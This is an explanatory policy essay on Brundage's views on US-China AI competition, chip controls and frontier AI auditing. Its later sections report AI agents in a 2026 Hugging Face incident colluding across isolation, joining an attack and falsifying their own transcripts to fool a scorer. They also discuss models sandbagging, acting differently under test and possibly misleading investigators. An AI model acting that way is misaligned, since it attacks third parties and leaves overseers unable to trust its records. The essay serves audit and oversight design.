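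### Why Brundage thinks no country can monopolize AI

Two governments racing to build advanced AI face a similar choice but have fewer remedies, because no court or regulator has authority over both. They also have more to lose. If one country could win a lasting monopoly on superhuman AI, it would gain enormously by racing ahead, and its rival would find it too risky to be careful.

Brundage argues that no country can win such a monopoly. He made the case in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and that anyone can download. He wrote that to match and then exceed human abilities, a developer needs only scale (computing power and data worth millions to billions of dollars) and skill (dozens to hundreds of talented scientists and engineers). At OpenAI he had watched competitors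 match each advance, usually within months and at much lower cost, because they could build on published methods. DeepSeek had done the same with at most tens of thousands of high-end chips, and would get more of them.

Brundage concluded that nothing short of a ruinous war would stop China from building very powerful AI, and that even second place would bring great military and economic power. He accepted the popular comparison of R1 to Sputnik, the first satellite. But unlike most people, he thought Sputnik showed that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it tried, as others soon did, rather than that the Soviet Union was ahead in technology overall.

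In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) proposed a "dual-track" strategy for the United States: compete hard with China while cooperating with it on shared dangers. They pointed to the Cold War, when the superpowers competed over nuclear weapons and reactor sales but also signed arms control treaties and set up hotlines. In AI, the two governments could share methods for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, exchange lessons about keeping AI under human control, and agree on rules for military use. Each would need a way to check that the other was complying, probably by tracking its use of computing power.

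Brundage and Werner also wanted the US government to reassure the Chinese Communist Party that it would not use AI to undermine the party's rule. A party that feared for its survival might cut corners on safety, hurry plans to invade Taiwan, or merge China's AI companies into a single national champion. They thought it could also build a data center of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could.

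If Brundage is right that nobody can win a monopoly, the payoff for racing alone is lower, and the two countries are closer to the version of the example above with 2.5, where trust can make a difference. Otherwise, reassurance will do little.

Brundage gave the main reason for doubt in his own post, where he allowed that the US might build dramatically better models than China if AI systems took over the engineering work and set off an "intelligence explosion". Past competitors caught up in months because progress was slow enough that a delay of months left them only slightly behind. If AI speeds up its own development, the same delay could leave a rival much further behind. Brundage and Werner replied in part that a tenfold increase in computing power yields much less than a tenfold increase in performance. This limits what the leader gains from extra chips, but a modest performance advantage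 could still be decisive in areas such as hacking.

### Chip controls and stolen models

Brundage considers Chinese AI inevitable, but he supports US export controls on chips and wants the government to enforce them better. In January 2025 he complained to ChinaTalk about an opinion article suggesting that DeepSeek's success had made the controls irrelevant. Reasoning models like R1 need a lot of computing power every time someone uses them, so a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies even if its best model is just as good. Brundage and Werner judged that the controls had slowed China's progress on balance, although the restrictions had also pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. Controls can delay China and limit how widely it uses AI, but they cannot stop it from developing the technology. The policy is therefore consistent with the rest of Brundage's argument,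 though it makes reassuring Beijing harder.

Controls on chips do little good if a rival can steal the finished model. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage disagreed with people who think AI companies cannot stop a determined government from stealing their models, or could do so only by crippling their own research. He agreed the problem was very hard. Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He expected training a leading model to cost more than that soon, which would give a government good reason to spend as much on stealing one.

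He also described how competition discourages better security. No company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so one that halved the speed of its research to protect its models would fall behind. A careless company might also face no consequences for a theft, if the public never heard about it. This is an example of the problem in the 2019 paper, and Brundage proposed a similar remedy, in which governments and companies would share the cost of developing security tools.

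Brundage's plan is to concentrate on protecting model weights and accept that many other secrets will leak. An employee can memorize an idea for a better training method and pass it on in a sentence or two. But the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a few terabytes, and almost nobody needs a copy to use the model, even inside the company. He imagined a data center whose cables would carry only approved kinds of questions and answers, up to a daily limit. Several people would have to agree before anyone could move the weights out.

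Securing a model's weights would not stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Brundage thought in March 2025 that people sometimes overstated the effect of distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, treats it as a major threat and accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. If Anthropic is right, securing the weights protects less of the American lead than Brundage hoped, though anyone who wanted the exact model would still have to steal its weights.

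### What chips make possible

Brundage and 18 co-authors also studied how governments could use control over computing power, or compute, to steer AI. Their paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large data centers are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, which can't be copied the way files can. Officials can count chips and measure what they do. Finally, only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making chips.

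Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, direct computing power toward beneficial uses, and enforce rules. The study's examples include an international registry of chips, mandatory reports of large training runs, and hardware that lets a dangerous run proceed only if several parties consent. The authors disagreed about which of these, if any, would be desirable. They warned that badly designed controls could expose private data and trade secrets or give too much power to whoever runs them. Controls would also miss dangerous specialized models that need little compute.

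The study's most useful idea for relations between rival countries is that chips can serve as evidence of what a rival is doing. Two governments can't see each other's intentions, but they might be able to count each other's data centers, which would give them a reason to trust an agreement.

This use of chips conflicts with export controls. Among the risks Sastry and colleagues listed was "decoupling", the risk that countries cut off from a supply chain will build their own. Inspectors can track chips most easily when everyone buys from the same few companies. The longer the United States refuses to sell China its best chips, the more reason China has to develop a supply chain that outsiders cannot monitor.

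### Would a larger American lead make agreement easier?

Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but says the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers, and act against distillation. It thinks these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that when the race is close, companies release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate.

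The 2019 paper partly supports this. Askell and colleagues also thought that close competition makes cooperation harder, and a leader with a year to spare has time to be careful. But an agreement needs both governments, and one that is far behind may suspect that safety rules are meant to keep it there. It also has less to offer in return. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the measures it recommends, because they would weaken its Chinese competitors.

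Recent evidence on chips supports Anthropic's position, though Anthropic selected that evidence. The company cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI developers. Anthropic says that China has abundant, cheap energy but cannot make enough advanced chips, partly because it lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. This weakens Brundage and Werner's warning about a sudden 10-gigawatt data center, since China could probably power one but would struggle to fill it with chips.

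Other evidence supports Brundage. Anthropic itself estimated that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead of China's in May 2026, a small lead given the huge American advantage in chips.

Anthropic attributes China's ability to keep up largely to smuggling and distillation, and cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. Brundage attributes it to skill and published research. Washington has not closed the loopholes, but if it did and Chinese models then fell years behind, Anthropic's explanation would be the better one.

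None of these figures shows when Beijing would be willing to make a deal. After a summit in Beijing in 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, as the Carnegie Endowment reported in July. At the time, the US had a large lead in chips and a small one in models, so both sides of the argument can cite the agreement as support. The agreement does suggest that talks can begin without a 12-month lead in models. The Carnegie Endowment recommended modest goals for the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former US official, hoped it would produce limits on Chinese AI and modest limits on American AI, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warned against treating it like an arms control negotiation.

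### A "CERN for AI" and an "IAEA for AI"

Soon after leaving OpenAI, Brundage described a more ambitious way to end the race. CERN is the European physics laboratory whose member countries share the cost of equipment that few could afford alone. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a “CERN for AI”*, he proposed that companies and countries pool their resources in one civilian project, which would become the world's leading developer of advanced AI. It would take four steps:

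1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centers.
2. Work together on safety research, and agree on a plan for building AI that far exceeds human intelligence.
3. Build it.
4. Share the benefits with the world, often through weaker versions of the most capable system.

Security should come first because a project that pooled its best ideas before securing them would be an attractive target for thieves. Brundage's main practical argument is that a project far ahead of its rivals would have "breathing room" and could take its time over safety. Anthropic makes much the same argument for an American lead. Brundage would give the lead to an international project, because everyone bears the risks of superhuman AI and so should benefit from it.

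Brundage suggested that rivals commit gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. They could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed. Both methods make joining less risky by reducing what a participant loses if the others back out, which is called "low exposure" in the 2019 paper.

He was less sure about other problems. The project could become a slow bureaucracy or put dangerous power in a few hands, so he wanted many countries and the public to share control. He had no settled answer on military AI. He thought the US should lead at first and that the project would soon have to address the question of China, though he admitted that the two governments barely trust each other. The Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of nuclear energy, failed, and Brundage acknowledged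 that his plan might fail in the same way. He was also not certain it was the right plan.

An "IAEA for AI" would be less ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that countries keep their promises, whereas CERN mainly does research, as Lawfare explains. An equivalent for AI would inspect the largest data centers and audit the systems inside them. Brundage likes the idea and thinks compute is easier to monitor than nuclear material, because one company, TSMC, dominates advanced chip manufacturing and another, ASML, makes essential equipment for it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues instead that access to AI is harder to restrict, because nuclear technology depends on scarce uranium and plutonium. That objection is strong for models, which anyone can copy, and weaker for the large numbers of advanced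 chips needed to train the best ones.

Brundage still thinks inspections would not be enough. He explained why in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in June 2025 while Israel was bombing Iran. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's nuclear program, but war still broke out. Inspectors' reports that a country has broken the rules do not settle what others should do about it.

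Inspections also miss things. The International Atomic Energy Agency could measure Iran's uranium enrichment more easily than it could tell whether the country's leaders had decided to build a bomb. In AI, inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centers, but not the thousand largest, and they might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed research.

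The last difficulty is how little time there might be to respond to a violation. The 2015 nuclear agreement was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, so that diplomats could respond if Iran broke the deal. Brundage thought some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours, minutes or even seconds, although he stressed that nobody knows. He suggested that AI systems might eventually do some of the inspecting, if all sides could trust them.

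### Slowing down

In the CERN proposal, Brundage wrote that if researchers had not made AI safe enough in time, the joint project could slow down for a while and use its computers for beneficial applications of existing AI. How long it could wait would depend on how close outsiders were to catching up. He was describing a merged project with a large lead, not saying that today's competing companies should slow down or pause. Under the same plan, the project would advance capabilities faster once the security and safety work had gone well. The 2024 compute study lists changing the pace of AI progress as an option for governments but does not recommend it.

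In 2026 people inside the industry began asking for a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for one. In September Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. A year earlier, Brundage and Werner had criticized him for advocating a world in which only the US has very advanced AI.

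Amodei does not want to stop altogether. His November follow-up calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would probably not be enough. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the US to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

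## Verifiable claims and independent audits of AI companies

An agreement to slow down works only if each party can check what the others are doing. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways AI companies could give rivals, regulators and the public evidence of what they are doing. The report has 59 authors and grew out of an April 2019 workshop.

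Its central idea is the verifiable claim, a statement precise enough for outsiders to test against evidence. The evidence only has to make the claim more or less likely to be true, not prove it as in mathematics.

More than 80 organizations had already published principles for developing AI. A principle such as "we put safety first" is not a verifiable claim, because no finding would contradict it. "No model is used internally before safety testing" comes closer, but outsiders would need to know which tests the company means and whether a researcher trying out a half-trained model counts as use. "No employee uses a model for company work until it has completed the tests in our published policy" would be testable, because a single exception would refute it.

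Transparency is not enough either. A company can publish hundreds of pages about its tests, and readers still have to take its word for what happened. Some of the best evidence also has to stay confidential because it contains trade secrets, personal data or details that would help an attacker. An outside auditor can examine that evidence in private and report whether the claim holds. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" compares this with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, technologies and institutions that keep planes safe rather than on an airline's publicity.

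They proposed ten mechanisms:

- Institutions: third-party audits, red-team exercises, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and sharing reports of AI incidents.
- Software: audit trails that record how a system was built and used, interpretability (methods for understanding how a model works), and machine learning that protects private data.
- Hardware: secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for universities.

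The last item is on the list because academics who cannot afford large experiments cannot check a company's results. On audits, the paper recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund them. It acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified and that governments would still have to regulate. Another weakness is that companies choose which claims to make. A company could keep the promise about internal testing while using tests that every model passes.

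### Auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, address that weakness by giving auditors two jobs. Auditors would check a company's claims, and they would also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
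- unintended behavior, such as an AI agent deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights
- harm that emerges from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

The authors compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that the categories covered every seriously harmful incident involving frontier AI. They left out slower changes, such as the loss of human skills and the transformation of the economy. Audits would therefore reveal little about much of what Brundage includes in AGI readiness, such as whether the public shares in AI's economic gains.

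The paper proposes that auditors examine the company as a whole because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the company. The auditor may have tested the best-behaved of many models. The company may later change the model's instructions or give it new tools. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. The company may also protect its public product well but leave the servers that hold the weights poorly protected. Auditors therefore need to understand how the company uses its chips and makes decisions, as well as how its models behave.

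The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports this argument, because an internal OpenAI model took part in it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of the model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and would gain from deeper access, but auditors who see only finished models cannot assess the earlier stages of development.

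This kind of audit requires access to model internals, versions without safeguards, incident reports, meeting notes and staff. To protect secrets, auditors could work on company premises or on monitored laptops, and each could see only part of the most sensitive material.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence their findings deserve. In January 2026 they gave these estimates for the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and stressed that the costs were very uncertain:

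| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

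The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The claim that no employee uses a model before it has completed its tests illustrates how the levels differ. This example is not in the paper, but it follows from the access the paper describes.

At AAL-1, the auditor studies one system. The company provides its testing policy, an organization chart, written statements and interviews with a few key people. The auditor can notice an obvious mismatch between the policy and the paperwork, but has to take the company's word for when employees began using the model. The auditor would miss a simple lie, as well as early use of a model they had never heard of.

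At AAL-2, the auditor also sees release checklists, decision records, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company divided its computing power. The auditor can rerun some tests and compare dates, which could catch a team that skipped a test to save time if the sample included that team. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a deliberately hidden model.

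At AAL-3, the auditor stays for years, can examine any model or decision, and reads internal messages about safety. Compute accounting, which tracks how the company's chips have been used, should reveal any large undisclosed training run. The auditor has to trust that the monitoring tools work and that at least one member of the audit teams is honest and competent. The company could still cheat by tampering with the tools or through collusion between several parties.

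At AAL-4, separately chosen teams inspect data centers at short notice, check chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. These measures should reveal even fairly small hidden computing jobs. A completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still let a job go undetected. Brundage and his coauthors think an agreement between the United States and China might need this level.

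At higher levels, a company could hide only smaller breaches, but the claim covers every employee and every model, and auditors cannot monitor them all perfectly. The authors recognize this difficulty. For example, someone could carry model weights out on a USB stick without leaving much trace.

### AVERI's part

Brundage co-founded AVERI to make such audits effective and universal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that is "more action-oriented than usual". It plans some pilot audits, but it mainly develops standards, tools and policy proposals. Its staff helped write AEF-1, a first standard for the terms on which outsiders evaluate AI, which he considers only a "bronze standard".

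AVERI has a small staff and no legal authority, so it can only persuade. Its donors include the foundation Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. No single donor provides most of its money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered it free use of their models. The sums may be modest, but AVERI has some of the same ties to the industry that it wants auditors to disclose.

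### Six days inside OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident led to an unusually deep outside investigation of an AI company's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

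OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and raised the total to about 1,300, more than four times the original number.

No team could have read all the transcripts in that time. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits. One AI reader overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models whose agents had misbehaved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

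Computing alone therefore cost about as much as *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for an entire AAL-1 audit. The paper's figures may be too low for companies that run thousands of agents at once.

OpenAI and METR limited the investigation to seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, and what fixes the company planned. The findings therefore explain the attack in detail but cannot confirm claims about OpenAI's safety practices.

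### A pledge and its terms

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Six days later, Brundage and more than 100 others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators who are independent, open about their methods and safe from retaliation, with secure funding even if their findings are unflattering.

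OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors on November 16. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

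The terms fall short of the letter in important ways, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) show.

| Subject | What the letter asks for | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same access as highly privileged employees | Transluce sees selected models and records, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
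| Employees | Candid one-to-one conversations | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
| Publication | Redactions only for specific reasons, such as privacy or security | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information |
| Board | Direct, unfiltered contact | Transluce can go directly to a board committee, which will receive its full report |
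| Range of views | Several organizations | Four organizations |

Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to that of employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but he concluded that it did not fulfill Altman's pledge, and Transluce's description of its access supports that conclusion.

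Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. This restriction matters especially for the claim about internal use, because the board committee could learn that a claim about these models was false, but the public could not learn it from Transluce.

Transluce's six-week project is closest to AAL-1. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, which is long enough for AAL-2. But AAL-2 also requires a broad look at the company's practices, and Apollo will investigate only one kind of danger.

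Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a co-author of the 2020 report. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused the three of breaking its policies on sensitive information and denied that the firings were about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what they may say will tell auditors less.

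### Objections to auditing

Companies that choose and pay their auditors can look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and limits on how much an auditor can depend on any one client. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. But METR took no fee from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues still admitted that concern for their relationships with companies had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A legal right of entry would reduce this pressure more than changing who pays, because auditors would no longer need an invitation.

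To address the related problem of redactions, the 2026 proposal would give the board the full report, have the auditor confirm that the public summary was fair, and allow an arbitrator to settle disputes. METR used a simpler version. Its report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important, but that is better than not knowing whether anything was missing.

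An auditor with access may also not be allowed to use what it learns. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds information without good reason, as financial auditors do. Refusal would then count against the company, instead of leaving readers to guess what a note about missing evidence means.

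Models may behave differently when they detect a test, which is a harder problem. The authors suggest keeping tests secret from the company, studying the model's internal workings and looking for deliberate underperformance. Embedded evaluators can also examine records of ordinary work, when a model has less reason to think anyone is testing it, but those records may be unreliable too. In January 2026 the authors thought AI was at least a few months from being able to scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine audits. In July, agents in the Hugging Face incident worked out how to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. These passages were easy to spot and were meant to fool an automated scorer, not an auditor, but auditors will still need records that agents cannot alter.

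Qualified auditors are also scarce. Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors, employ people who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so they stand to benefit from a system their own staff helped propose. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academics, bringing in specialists as subcontractors and protecting honest auditors from lawsuits. AI can take over some of the reading, but METR's experience suggests that it still needs expert supervision.

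Finally, companies can learn to satisfy an audit's checklist without becoming safer. The paper proposes keeping the goals of an audit fixed, letting its methods change, and creating a body to inspect the auditors. The model for this body is the US board that Congress set up to oversee financial auditors after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This is a reasonable answer, though the precedent also shows that auditors can fail for years before anyone inspects them properly.

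### From findings to action

Even a good audit achieves little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk and found no public record of a specific and proportionate company response to 154 of them (86%). Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

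These figures cover only what companies disclosed, so problems that a company fixed quietly are counted as having no response. They do show that outsiders usually cannot tell whether an evaluation changed anything. An audit of the whole company could help by checking later whether it had fixed the problem, but somebody would still need the power to require a fix.

Brundage and colleagues would begin with customers. Governments could require audits before buying AI for areas such as health and defense, and insurers could consider audits when setting prices. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since some developers sell nothing to governments and may gain by cutting corners. A general legal requirement could apply to the same companies that transparency laws already cover, and the draft federal legislation of 2026 includes regular outside audits. But because laws such as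 SB 53 set few standards, an auditor would mostly check whether a company follows its own rules.

### Whether auditing needs agreement about extinction

Brundage argues that people can support audits whatever they think about the risk of human extinction from AI. Independent testing of electrical products did not depend on a belief that electricity threatened human survival. AI should get ordinary scrutiny even if it is an ordinary technology, and the case for audits is stronger if it is more dangerous than that.

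The signatories of the September letter give him some support. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe; Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology; and Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition. Dean Ball, who is skeptical of much AI legislation, advises AVERI and co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, though its co-authors did not necessarily endorse every claim in it. The letter is weaker evidence of support outside the field, since many signatories are researchers or lead organizations that evaluate AI.

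People who agree that AI companies should be audited can still disagree about how demanding the audits should be. Someone worried mainly about faulty products might accept a few weeks of testing for each major system, but someone who fears extinction and suspects that companies will cheat would need much more. Brundage and his coauthors say that a very skeptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and in January 2026 they judged AAL-4 infeasible.
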